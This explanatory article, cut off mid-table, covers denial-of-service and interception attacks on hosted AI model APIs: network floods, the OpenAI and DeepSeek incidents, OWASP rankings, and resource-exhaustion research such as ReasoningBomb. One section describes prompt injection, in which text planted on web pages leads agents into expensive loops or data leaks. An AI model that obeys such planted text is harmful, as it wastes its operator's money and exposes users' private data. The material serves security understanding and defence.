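# Denial-of-service and man-in-the-middle attacks on AI model APIs

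## What is a model API, and where can it be attacked?

A model API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a hosted AI model and receive its output over a network. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their largest models in data centres and sell access to them through APIs. Many AI products, from customer-service chatbots to coding assistants, use a small amount of code to call another company's model rather than running their own.

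Two kinds of network attack that are decades older than language models also apply to model APIs. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack makes a service slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone between the client and the server reads or changes what they exchange. These attacks can do more harm when the target is a hosted model, because a single request can occupy expensive hardware for minutes, the provider usually charges by the amount of text it processes, and the reply may contain commands that the customer's software will run.

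### The path of one request

When a company's support chatbot relies on a hosted model, each question a user types goes first to the company's server, which is the API's client. The server builds a prompt around the question. The prompt usually includes standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents the server has looked up and descriptions of the tools the model may use. The server attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account, and sends everything over a connection encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security). The company can see all of this in plaintext, and so can anyone who has broken into its server or its logs.

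The company may send its requests through a router, a service that forwards them to one or more model providers. Customers use routers to reach many models through one account, or to switch when a provider fails. TLS protects one connection at a time, and the client's encrypted connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request, picks a provider and opens a second encrypted connection, so it can read the prompt and later the reply. It also holds a key that works at the provider, either its own or one that the customer has given it.

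Operators of the networks that carry these connections (office Wi-Fi, internet service providers, long-distance carriers) can read the addresses at both ends and usually the name of the server. They can also record the size and timing of every packet, but they cannot read the text.

A request first reaches the provider's network edge, the internet-facing machines that absorb floods of traffic and spread the load. Many online services hire an outside company such as Cloudflare to run this edge. That company's machines also handle plaintext if the TLS connection ends on them, but not if they only forward encrypted packets.

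The provider then looks up the API key to find the account, and a rate limiter compares the account's recent use with its rate limit, a cap on the requests or tokens it may use in a given time. These checks need little information about the prompt beyond its length, though they normally run on systems where the provider could read it. Rejecting a request at this stage, before the model runs, takes very little computation compared with generating an answer, so an attacker who wants to tie up the hardware that runs the model has to hold a valid account, steal one, or act through someone who has one.

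A request that passes goes to the scheduler, which queues it and assigns it to a group of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) with spare capacity. By now the text is usually a list of numbers, one per token, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can convert back into words. The accelerator ordinarily computes on unencrypted data in its own memory. Some services run the model in a protected part of the machine, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading what is inside. They supply an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running there, that the client can check before sending anything. Other services rely on access control and company policy to keep the provider's staff from reading prompts. The reply travels back along the same route, and every party that could read the request can read it.

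### Tokens, memory and price

Models process text in tokens, which are often parts of words. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of denial-of-service attacks on commercial model services, describes two stages of this processing. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass, which the paper describes as taking computation proportional to the prompt's length. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, with a full pass for each token, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Although the client knows how long its prompt is, nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. The client or the provider can set a maximum length.

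During both stages, the accelerator stores intermediate results for every token in the request so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the KV (key-value) cache, grows with every token read or written and takes up scarce accelerator memory until the request ends.

To produce a single token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory. One reading can serve many requests at once, so serving one customer at a time would waste most of the machine's capacity. Servers therefore process requests in batches, and in most modern systems new requests join a batch as old ones finish. Batching is a large part of why hosted models are affordable, but it also means that unrelated customers share the same memory and queue, so one customer's very long answer leaves less room for the others.

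Most APIs can stream the reply, sending each piece as the model generates it so that the user can start reading right away. The connection then stays open until generation ends, and the timing of the encrypted packets leaving the server follows the timing of the tokens.

A tool call is a structured instruction in the model's output, such as a database query or a shell command, that the client software executes. The client then adds the result to the conversation and sends a new request, often with the entire history. An agent is a program that repeats this cycle until the model has finished a task. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that one user request "can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", including failed steps that the agent keeps retrying.

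Providers usually charge per million tokens, with a higher price for output than for input. Reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer, usually count as output even when the customer never sees them. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10, which are invented but plausible prices. A 1,000-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer then costs 2.2 cents. If the model also generates 30,000 reasoning tokens for the same prompt, the total rises to 32.2 cents.

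### What an attack takes away

The attacks are easiest to tell apart by what the victim loses. In a denial-of-service attack, the victim loses availability, so legitimate users wait or get errors. If the traffic comes from many machines, the attack is called a distributed denial of service (DDoS). In a denial-of-wallet attack, the service keeps running, but the attacker causes usage that the owner must pay for. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the victim can lose confidentiality, when the attacker reads prompts and replies, or integrity, when the attacker changes them. A loss of integrity can be severe when the API is used for tool calls, because a changed reply may run as a command on the customer's machine.

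Outages and financial losses often have the same cause. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, traces both to applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". Which one occurs depends a good deal on the victim's settings. An application that adds capacity automatically and has no spending limit will stay available while its bill grows, whereas one with a hard cap will stop serving users when it reaches the cap.

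OWASP describes denial of wallet as a burden on the provider. That fits a provider with a free tier or a flat monthly fee, where extra use brings in no extra revenue. If the API charges by the token, the provider gets paid for the attack traffic, and the customer whose API key was sent with it bears the loss.

### Who attacks, and from where

An attacker's position largely determines what they can do. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control, can send enormous volumes of traffic without an account, but its requests fail at authentication. It can therefore exhaust only the edge and the systems that check keys.

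An attacker with an account gets much further in. Li and colleagues assume an ordinary customer who can only send text and see how much text comes back. This attacker pays for tokens, so the aim is to get as much output as possible for each token spent. Li and colleagues give ten requests per minute as an example of the caps that commercial services impose. Such a cap stops a crude flood, but it counts a ten-minute request the same as a one-second request.

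The end users of a customer's application don't need API accounts. When someone types a message into a company's support chatbot, the message is sent under the company's key, so the company is charged for it and it counts toward the company's rate limit. If one user exhausts that limit, the provider, which may see only a single busy customer, starts refusing requests from all the other users too.

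In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts text where an agent is likely to read it, such as a web page, and the agent's own client carries that text into the model. The attacker may never contact either company. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) attributes the problem to the architecture of models, which take in the system prompt, the user's request and retrieved text as a single stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark some as commands and others as data. A model can therefore follow hostile text in a page as if it were a legitimate instruction. This can send an agent into long and expensive loops, and it can also leak private data if the agent has access to that data and some means of sending it out.

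In most model APIs, anyone who holds a key can use it, so a thief who finds one in public code or takes it from a laptop can spend the owner's money and use up the owner's allowance. The key may also give the thief access to files or past responses that the account stores with the provider, but it does not decrypt anyone's traffic.

The other positions are on the route itself. A passive observer records encrypted traffic without altering it and can learn only from its sizes and timings. An active on-path attacker controls a link, such as a rogue Wi-Fi access point, and can delay or cut the connection even when TLS is working. To read or change the text, this attacker needs TLS to fail or the client to skip its TLS checks. Neither a router operator nor anyone who breaks into the router has to defeat encryption, because the customer has chosen to send the router plaintext.

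| Position | Availability | Money | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet without an account | Yes, at the edge | Only the cost of absorbing traffic | No | No |
| Account holder | Yes, with costly requests | Provider's, on free or flat-rate plans | Only through side channels | No |
| End user of an application | Yes, by using up the application's limit | Customer's | Only what the application leaks | Only through flaws in the application |
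| Planter of web content | Yes, by sending agents into loops | Customer's | Yes, if the agent can send data out | Yes, through the agent's actions |
| Key thief | Yes, by using up the owner's limit | Key owner's | Data stored in the account, at most | Seldom |
| Passive observer | No | No | Inferences from size and timing | No |
| Active on-path attacker | Yes, by cutting traffic | Only if TLS fails | Full text only if TLS fails | Only if TLS fails |
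| Router operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker can also hold several of these positions in turn. For example, the operator of a malicious router becomes a key thief by copying a customer's provider key, and can keep using it at the customer's expense after the customer stops using the router.

### The OWASP category and its rank

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance for developers. Its Top 10 for large language model (LLM) Applications includes an entry for attacks on model availability and cost. Respan (2026), a company that sells monitoring and testing tools for AI agents, reports that this entry was called "Model Denial of Service" and ranked fourth in the 2023 list. For the 2025 list, published in November 2024, OWASP renamed the entry "Unbounded Consumption", merged a separate entry on model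 theft into it and ranked it tenth. The entry is sixth in the list that OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026.

The new name is broader. Of the seven examples in the 2025 text, four concern load or cost: floods of inputs of varying length, denial of wallet, inputs that overflow the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), and unusually demanding queries. The other three concern copying the model or extracting information about it.

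The 2026 edition shifts the emphasis again, from outages to what OWASP calls cost asymmetry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the document: "Attackers can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The same sentence lists crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as the means. According to Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the official text, OWASP also warns that tool protocols such as MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools) can turn one request into a chain of further operations, and that traditional limits on the number of requests are no longer enough. Invicti reports that OWASP also calls for cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop a runaway agent.

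Sixth place in OWASP's ranking reflects practitioners' votes more than recorded incidents. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this weighting so that one noisy year of data would not overturn a consensus. If the ranking were a plain weighted average of ranks, an entry that stood eight places higher in the incident record than in the vote would gain two places.

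The two ingredients agree poorly. The security consultant Rock Lambros gives the figures in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). He reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the expert ranking and the incident record. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, which is consistent with anything from no real agreement to moderate agreement. Lambros also describes the expert side as a survey of roughly 29 practitioners, whereas Invicti describes it as the judgment of hundreds. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, so the larger number may count everyone who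 worked on the document and the smaller one only those who completed the ranking survey. If so, three-quarters of the weight comes from a few dozen people at most.

After combining the vote and the record, OWASP ranked this group of risks sixth, above misinformation and below data poisoning. The ranking doesn't measure attack frequency or average loss, and a climb of four places does not establish that attacks have become more common. Advait Patel, a security engineer who also spoke to ReversingLabs, made the same point about an entry that had fallen, calling its drop "a relative move on a crowded list". It is also unclear how much the vote and the record each contributed to Unbounded Consumption's rise. Invicti and ReversingLabs report how far the two diverged on prompt injection and misinformation, but not on this entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk,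 Despite Limited Incidents* attributes the rise to the resources and costs involved, which explains OWASP's concern but doesn't show how often the attack has occurred.

The incident data also probably leans towards software bugs and misses much of the abuse of systems that work as designed. Lambros points out that a CVE, an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, describes a specific fault in a specific version of a product, and that prompt injection does not fit that description. Much of Unbounded Consumption does not fit it either. A serving program that crashes on malformed input can get a CVE, but a customer whose stolen key ran up a large bill has no faulty version to report, and neither has a provider whose service slowed down under valid requests that took a lot of computation.

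The list has no separate entry for interception. Respan's summary of the 2026 entry on Sensitive Information Disclosure includes timing and token length among the ways data can leak, so that entry covers the passive observer. A router that rewrites replies would fit best under Supply Chain, next to tampered models and poisoned components.

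## Can an ordinary traffic flood take a model API offline?

A traffic flood can make a model API unreachable even if none of its requests reach the model. All customers reach the API through the same internet links, name servers, decryption proxies and key checks, and if any of these fails, the accelerators behind it sit idle. The attacker needs no account and no knowledge of language models. OpenAI linked an outage of its API in November 2023 to an apparent attack of this kind. The causes of a longer disruption in January 2025 at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, are harder to establish.

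### Floods of packets

The simplest flood sends more data than the victim's internet link can carry. The packets don't have to contain a valid request. Once the link is full, routers drop legitimate packets along with the hostile ones. As a rough scale, Cloudflare (2026) reports that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a single server, 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and a terabit per second (1,000 gigabits) strains even major internet infrastructure. Prompts use little bandwidth by comparison. Ten thousand text prompts a second, at ten kilobytes each, come to 0.8 gigabits per second, so a provider that sized its links only for its customers' text would have little room to absorb an attack.

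Other packet floods exhaust the machines at the end of the link. In a SYN flood, the attacker starts opening connections and never finishes. The server reserves memory for each half-open connection until it has none left for real clients. Cloudflare (2025) found this to be the most common network-layer method in the first quarter of 2025. A UDP flood sends packets without opening a connection first, and the target has to check whether any program is listening for each one and respond (Cloudflare, 2026). Both floods load network equipment and operating systems before the provider checks for an API key.

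Attackers can also get other people's servers to send the traffic. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a small query to a public server and forges the return address, so that the reply goes to the victim. This works over UDP because the server answers without first checking that the sender is really at that address. Attackers prefer services whose replies are much larger than the queries, such as DNS (which translates names into network addresses), NTP (which synchronises clocks) and Memcached (which stores data for quick retrieval). If a reply is A times as large as the query, then

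traffic at the victim = A × traffic sent by the attacker

For CLDAP, a protocol for querying an organisation's directory, Cloudflare puts A in the tens to hundreds. With A = 50, two gigabits per second of forged queries become 100 gigabits per second at the victim. The victim's logs contain the addresses of the reflecting servers, not the attacker's.

A provider can also become unreachable while its API is working normally. In a DNS flood, a botnet overwhelms the name servers that hold the API's address, so clients that have not looked it up recently can't find it. DNS floods made up 25.7% of network-layer attacks in Cloudflare's data for the first quarter of 2026 and 40.0% in the second.

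### Floods of requests

An HTTP flood consists of well-formed web requests. Each request needs a completed connection, so the attacker can't forge the return address and has to use real machines or relay the traffic through proxies. The provider's servers must decrypt each request, parse it and check its key before they can refuse it. Each refusal takes little compute, but millions of refusals per second can alone exhaust the decryption proxies, the gateway or the account database.

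In August 2023, attackers began using Rapid Reset, a technique that greatly increased the number of requests each machine could send. It exploits HTTP/2, a version of the web's request protocol that lets a client run many requests at once on one connection. Each request has its own stream, and the server limits how many streams can be open at the same time, often to 100. A client may cancel a request, as a browser does when the user scrolls past an image that hasn't loaded, and the cancelled stream immediately stops counting towards the limit. An attacker can therefore keep sending and cancelling requests without waiting for replies or reaching the limit. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) reports that engineers reproduced the attack against a test server with a limit of 100 streams. One captured packet held 525 requests, and the server registered no violation.

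Cancelling a request does not undo the work it has already started. An edge proxy typically passes each request to another machine right after reading it, so cancelled work can pile up faster than the system clears it. At Cloudflare, the proxy that decrypts traffic had to pass every request to a second proxy, which decides what to block. The link between the two filled up on some servers, and legitimate users got errors. These errors affected about 1% of requests during the first wave, with peaks of around 12% for a few seconds on 29 August.

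The attack reached 201 million requests per second from about 20,000 machines, or roughly 10,000 per machine. Cloudflare estimates that the entire web normally handles one to three billion requests per second. *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) reports a peak of 398 million requests per second in a two-minute attack and lists APIs among the services at risk. A model API that decrypts requests on one machine and checks keys on another could fail at the same point as Cloudflare's proxies.

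Software makers issued patches. In August 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University disclosed a related flaw, MadeYouReset, in which the server sends the resets. The flaw affected a limited number of unpatched servers, according to *MadeYouReset* (Forster, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) describes intermittent outages that affected both the API and ChatGPT. The company began investigating at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November, announced a fix at 12:41 and was reporting outages again by 17:23. At 19:49 it attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 the next day, about 25 hours after the first notice. OpenAI didn't disclose the volume of traffic, name an attacker or identify which part of its system had failed.

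OpenAI took almost eight hours to reach even that cautious wording. Chief executive Sam Altman had suggested that week that demand for newly announced products was the cause, The Stack reported. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake and taken real users for an attack. An HTTP flood and a popular launch are easy to confuse because both produce valid-looking requests faster than the system can handle them.

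A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram. SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* linked the group to Russian hackers, but US prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running it. The indictment, *United States of America v. Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), alleges that the group attacked OpenAI's servers on 7 and 8 November and significantly disrupted ChatGPT. Its passage on OpenAI doesn't mention the API, so the evidence that the API also went down comes from OpenAI's notice.

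An indictment contains allegations rather than findings, though prosecutors probably had more evidence than the group's boasts. The group usually posted links to a service that tests whether a website is reachable, which can show that a site is down but not who took it down. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the US government had seized the group's servers after arresting the brothers in March 2024.

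The attack was probably an HTTP flood. According to Krebs on Security, the group rented cloud servers and relayed its traffic through other people's open proxies. The security firm CrowdStrike described the group's usual method as sending bogus requests to API endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts requests from software. Neither OpenAI nor the prosecutors described the traffic in this attack. The group sold its service for as little as $150 a day, with up to 100 attacks included. Prosecutors also allege that it attacked api.x.ai, an API address for the Grok models, on 6 January 2024, but they don't say whether that attack had any effect.

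### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after releasing its R1 model, DeepSeek announced "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. The notice quoted in The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* said existing users could still log in. NTD's *DeepSeek Says It Will Limit User Registration After ‘Large-Scale Malicious’ Attacks* (2025) noted that the company also reported a "major outage" affecting its API and log-ins. DeepSeek did not specify the type of attack, TechTarget (2025) reported, and did not answer questions about it.

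The details come from two Chinese security firms. NSFOCUS, which sells DDoS protection, detected three waves of attacks on the address of api.deepseek.com, one a day from 25 to 27 January. They lasted 35 minutes on average and mainly used NTP and Memcached reflection. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) also describes two longer waves against the chat service, the first on the day R1 came out. DeepSeek moved its services to a new network address on 28 January, and further waves against the API, the chat service and the main website followed that afternoon.

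The other firm, XLab, saw a wider mix of methods. Its findings appeared in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. XLab reported suspected HTTP attacks through proxies in early January, then mostly reflection attacks between 20 and 26 January. On 27 and 28 January the attackers switched to HTTP floods that imitated normal users and were much harder to filter, and they also made large numbers of password-guessing attempts.

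Two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attack on DeepSeek on 30 January, with waves at 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. XLab counted 16 servers controlling them and more than 100 times as many attack commands as two days before, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). RapperBot could launch very large attacks. US prosecutors, who later charged its alleged administrator, said its attacks averaged 2 to 3 terabits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*.

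These reports are good evidence that people attacked DeepSeek, but they don't show how much of the outage the attacks caused. Neither firm said how much traffic reached DeepSeek's servers, and a hundredfold rise in commands need not mean a hundredfold rise in traffic. The three waves that NSFOCUS recorded against the API before the address change lasted about an hour and three-quarters in total. Yet the API had not fully recovered by the evening of 28 January, and a Global Times reporter found the developer platform closed for maintenance the next morning. The HTTP floods may have done more damage than the reflection attacks, or recovery may have been slow. DeepSeek may also have been short of capacity, since its app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps.

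DeepSeek's decision to limit registration to people with Chinese mobile numbers also suggests that reflection was not the whole problem. A reflection attack needs no account, so the limit would not stop one. It would help against automated sign-ups, or against more new customers than the service could handle.

The firms' claims about the attackers are even weaker. NSFOCUS inferred a professional team partly from how quickly the attacks followed DeepSeek to its new address. But anyone targeting api.deepseek.com by name gets the new address from an ordinary DNS lookup, and the next waves began about 13 hours after DeepSeek's announcement. NSFOCUS also listed the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia as the top sources of attack infrastructure. In a reflection attack, such a list may show little more than where the misconfigured servers are. XLab identified two botnets for hire, which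 suggests that somebody paid for the last waves but doesn't indicate who.

### How common the attacks are

Cloudflare, which sells DDoS protection, regularly publishes counts of the DDoS attacks it blocks. It sees only the traffic that reaches its own network, so its totals can rise because it has gained customers or because attacks have become more frequent.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
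|---|---|---|---|
| Network-layer attacks blocked | 5.9 million | 23.2 million | 18.2 million |
| HTTP attack traffic blocked | 2.4 million attacks | 29.64 trillion requests | 14.4 trillion requests |
| Network-layer attacks that ended within ten minutes | 89% | 90.6% | 96% |

*Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) gives a total of 36.2 million attacks of both kinds for the first nine months of 2025, which is 170% of the total for all of 2024. The largest peaked at 29.7 terabits per second and came from Aisuru, a botnet of one to four million infected devices. Attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that police action against Aisuru and three other botnets may explain the fall. The number of small attacks grew over the same period, and 98% of network-layer attacks in the third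 quarter stayed below one gigabit per second.

Only one of these figures concerns AI companies specifically. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that HTTP attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% from August to September 2025. This is a peak monthly change, and they publish neither the starting level nor the names of the services. If August was quiet, a few attacks could account for the rise. They also mention a poll and a legal review that brought AI into the news in September, but give no evidence that either motivated an attacker. The figure shows that AI services attract floods, but not that they attract more than other companies or that the rise lasted.

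### Outages without an attacker

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported a different explanation from each company, although the timing might suggest a coordinated attack. OpenAI found a routing error that had kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for about half an hour. Anthropic traced the errors in its API and other Claude services to an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

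None of these explanations involves an attack. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", so other companies evidently relied on the Memphis centre too. A single fault there could have affected several services, but no company has confirmed that this happened. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the failures were a coincidence or had a hidden common cause.

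A failure at Microsoft later that month shows in more detail how a model service can collapse under load. Before the Azure OpenAI Service runs a model, it has to look up the customer's account information. On 29 September, Microsoft updated an internal service in its Sweden Central region at a busy time of day, which cleared the stored copies of that information. Two software defects made the problem worse, and traffic to the lookup system rose to about 20 times its normal level. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the system ran out of network connections. Its machines then failed their health checks, which depended on reaching a database, and restarted automatically. Retries from other services added to the load on the remaining machines.

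Customers had intermittent errors for almost six hours. Adding machines and memory did not fix the problem, and recovery began only when engineers changed the health check. An HTTP flood that reached a similar lookup system could plausibly start the same chain of failures while the accelerators kept working.

### What the edge can filter, and at what cost

Large networks spread a flood out before they filter it. With anycast, the operator announces the same network address from many locations, and internet routing takes each packet to one that is usually nearby. Traffic from a worldwide botnet is then split among hundreds of sites. Cloudflare has sites in more than 330 cities and a total capacity of 500 terabits per second, about 17 times the 29.7-terabit Aisuru attack. The real margin is smaller because a botnet concentrated in one region mostly hits the sites in that region.

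Scrubbing means passing traffic through machines that discard hostile packets and forward the rest. It works well against reflection attacks, which consist of replies to queries the victim never sent. Some companies divert their traffic to a scrubbing centre only once they notice an attack. Yoachimik and Pacheco argue that this is too slow, since most attacks end within ten minutes. Their employer sells always-on scrubbing, but their argument holds for any company that takes several minutes to react. On-demand scrubbing could still have shortened the half-hour waves against DeepSeek.

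Connection limits stop clients that abuse a protocol, if the operator sets them correctly. After Rapid Reset, Cloudflare began counting cancellations and closing connections that misused them. It also temporarily blocked participating addresses from using HTTP/2 anywhere on its network. Cloudflare also cut the number of simultaneous streams to 64, without knowing that many browsers are built to open up to 100. The server rejected any streams over the limit, a second defence treated the rejections as signs of abuse and closed the connection, and some legitimate pages failed to load. Cloudflare then raised the limit to 100.

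Bot detection looks for known attackers and unusual clients. Nearly 70% of the HTTP attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2025 came from botnets it already knew, and about 20% involved fake browsers or other suspicious details. A website can also send a browser challenge, such as a script to run or a puzzle to solve, to a visitor that might be a bot. These challenges don't suit a model API because the client is usually a program on a server, with no browser to run the script and nobody to solve the puzzle. The program expects structured data, so it reports an error when it receives a web page instead.

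Almost all legitimate API traffic is automated, so automated behaviour is not the warning sign it would be on a website. A request's source address is also less informative, because both honest customers and groups like Anonymous Sudan rent cloud servers. An API therefore depends more on rejecting invalid keys with little computation, limiting requests from each address and, once a key is valid, limiting requests from each account. Kiner and April recommend rate limiting even for customers behind Google's edge, because millions of requests can still get through when the edge absorbs hundreds of millions per second.

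Automatic protection can also make an outage worse. SecurityWeek reported that in one Azure outage, which lasted about ten hours, a DDoS attack triggered Microsoft's defences and a bug in them amplified the attack's impact.

A maintenance error at an infrastructure supplier, not an attack, started OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026. It cut off traffic to one region at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, and some users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex began to see errors. Service started to recover at 11:16, but the supplier's automatic DDoS protection then switched on in other regions and dropped traffic, according to OpenAI (2026). Engineers had to get the supplier to lift the protection from critical systems and raise its network limits. Full service returned at about 2:26 p.m., so nearly half of the outage came after recovery had begun.

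OpenAI did not name the supplier, but it was probably Microsoft. An outage in Azure's West US region began in the same minute, and *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) lists the end of Microsoft's repair as 11:26, when OpenAI also reported that the region's connections were back. OpenAI also did not explain what triggered the protection. Many clients may have retried their failed requests at once when the connection returned, causing a surge that resembled a flood. OpenAI is working with the supplier on faster, more targeted DDoS mitigation and clearer alerts when traffic approaches a limit.

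## How can a short prompt force a model to do a great deal of work?

A traffic flood needs millions of requests because each one takes little computation to handle. An attacker with a valid account can instead send a handful of requests that each take a lot. Most of the computation goes into generating the model's output, and a short prompt can lead to a very long output. Reasoning models have widened the gap between prompt length and computation, since they may generate tens of thousands of tokens before they begin their answer.

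### What one request costs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, a study of attacks on reasoning models, approximate the provider's cost for one request as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_reasoning + L_out)

L_in, L_reasoning and L_out are the numbers of tokens in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. κ (kappa) is the average cost of processing one token, including accelerator time, memory and energy. The attacker directly controls only L_in. The model keeps generating until it produces a special end-of-sequence token, unless it reaches a limit first:

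generated tokens = min(output cap, context window − L_in, natural stopping point)

An attack tries to push the natural stopping point past the other two limits.

Using a single κ is a simplification. Generating a token in decode usually takes more resources than reading one in prefill, so the formula understates how much more demanding a long answer is than a long prompt.

It also ignores the fact that later tokens cost more than earlier ones. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which relates each new token to all the tokens before it. If the model generates G tokens (reasoning and answer together), the computation grows as

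prefill: L_in²·d + L_in·d²

decode: G·L_in·d + G²·d + G·d²

where d is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The terms with d² come from layers that do the same amount of work for every token. The remaining terms come from attention. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, note that with a KV cache the cost of each step is closer to linear in the length of the text so far. This is consistent with the squared term. The first generated token looks back at L_in tokens, the next at L_in + 1, and so on, which adds up to about G·L_in + G²/2. Doubling a long output therefore roughly quadruples the attention work.

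Suppose an ordinary request has a 100-token prompt, 200 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. It takes an estimated 600κ of computation. An attacker sends a shorter, 60-token puzzle that leads to 30,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. By the same estimate, this request takes 30,560κ, or 51 times as much. The attention work during decode rises about 2,700-fold, from 175,000 look-backs to 467 million. In a large model the d² terms still dominate at this length, so the total computation rises by a factor much closer to 51 than to 2,700.

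### From sponge examples to reasoning models

In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use more energy and respond more slowly. They found some of these inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of inputs and keeps those that use the most energy or take the longest. Gu and colleagues explain one way such inputs can work. Some chips skip calculations involving a zero, so an attacker looks for inputs that produce few zeros inside the network. Gu and colleagues compare these attacks to older ones on ordinary software, in which a small input makes a program take its slowest path.

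Attackers found a simpler target in language models, the length of the output. An attack called Engorgio adjusts a prompt until the model is unlikely to produce the end-of-sequence token. The attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the adjustments, and companies with closed models keep those secret. The resulting prompts also look like gibberish. AutoDoS works without the parameters. It repeatedly rewrites a prompt and uses the model's replies to choose which version to develop further.

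When Liu and colleagues ran Engorgio and AutoDoS against ten models, Engorgio's prompts produced fewer than 750 tokens on average. The test was hard on Engorgio, which was designed for models whose parameters the attacker can read. AutoDoS produced 11,585 tokens, but its prompts averaged 5,215 tokens and little of the output was reasoning.

Reasoning models can generate thousands of hidden tokens before giving a one-line answer, so an attack on the reasoning phase can increase the computation while the visible reply looks normal.

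### ReasoningBomb

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has one or more ordinary subscriptions, which charge a flat fee and limit messages rather than tokens. The attacker can't see inside the provider's model but can experiment on open models. The provider screens both prompts and replies.

The researchers argue that a practical attack must have three properties: a short prompt must produce a long response (amplification), both must resemble normal use (stealth), and the attacker must be able to search efficiently for better prompts (optimisability). The search is hard because an attacker who scores each prompt by running it waits longer as the prompts improve. On the researchers' own server, a weak prompt took 23 seconds to run and a strong one took 191 seconds.

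To avoid the wait, they trained a small neural network to predict the length of the reasoning from the internal state of an open model that has just read the prompt. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions had a correlation with the true lengths of 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match) on the training data, but only 0.56 on new puzzles. They were still good enough to guide reinforcement learning, which rewarded another model for writing short puzzles with long predicted reasoning. The researchers also rewarded variety, because the model otherwise kept writing almost the same puzzle.

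They tested the puzzles on two models without a reasoning phase (DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2), five open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2, Nemotron-3-Nano and two versions of Qwen3) and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Puzzles of up to 256 tokens made the eight reasoning models generate an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens. The table shows all generated tokens, including the answer, for these puzzles and several comparisons.

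| Prompts | Average of ten models | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 791 | 401 | 1,232 |
| Everyday reasoning questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 6,407 | 4,253 | 1,505 |
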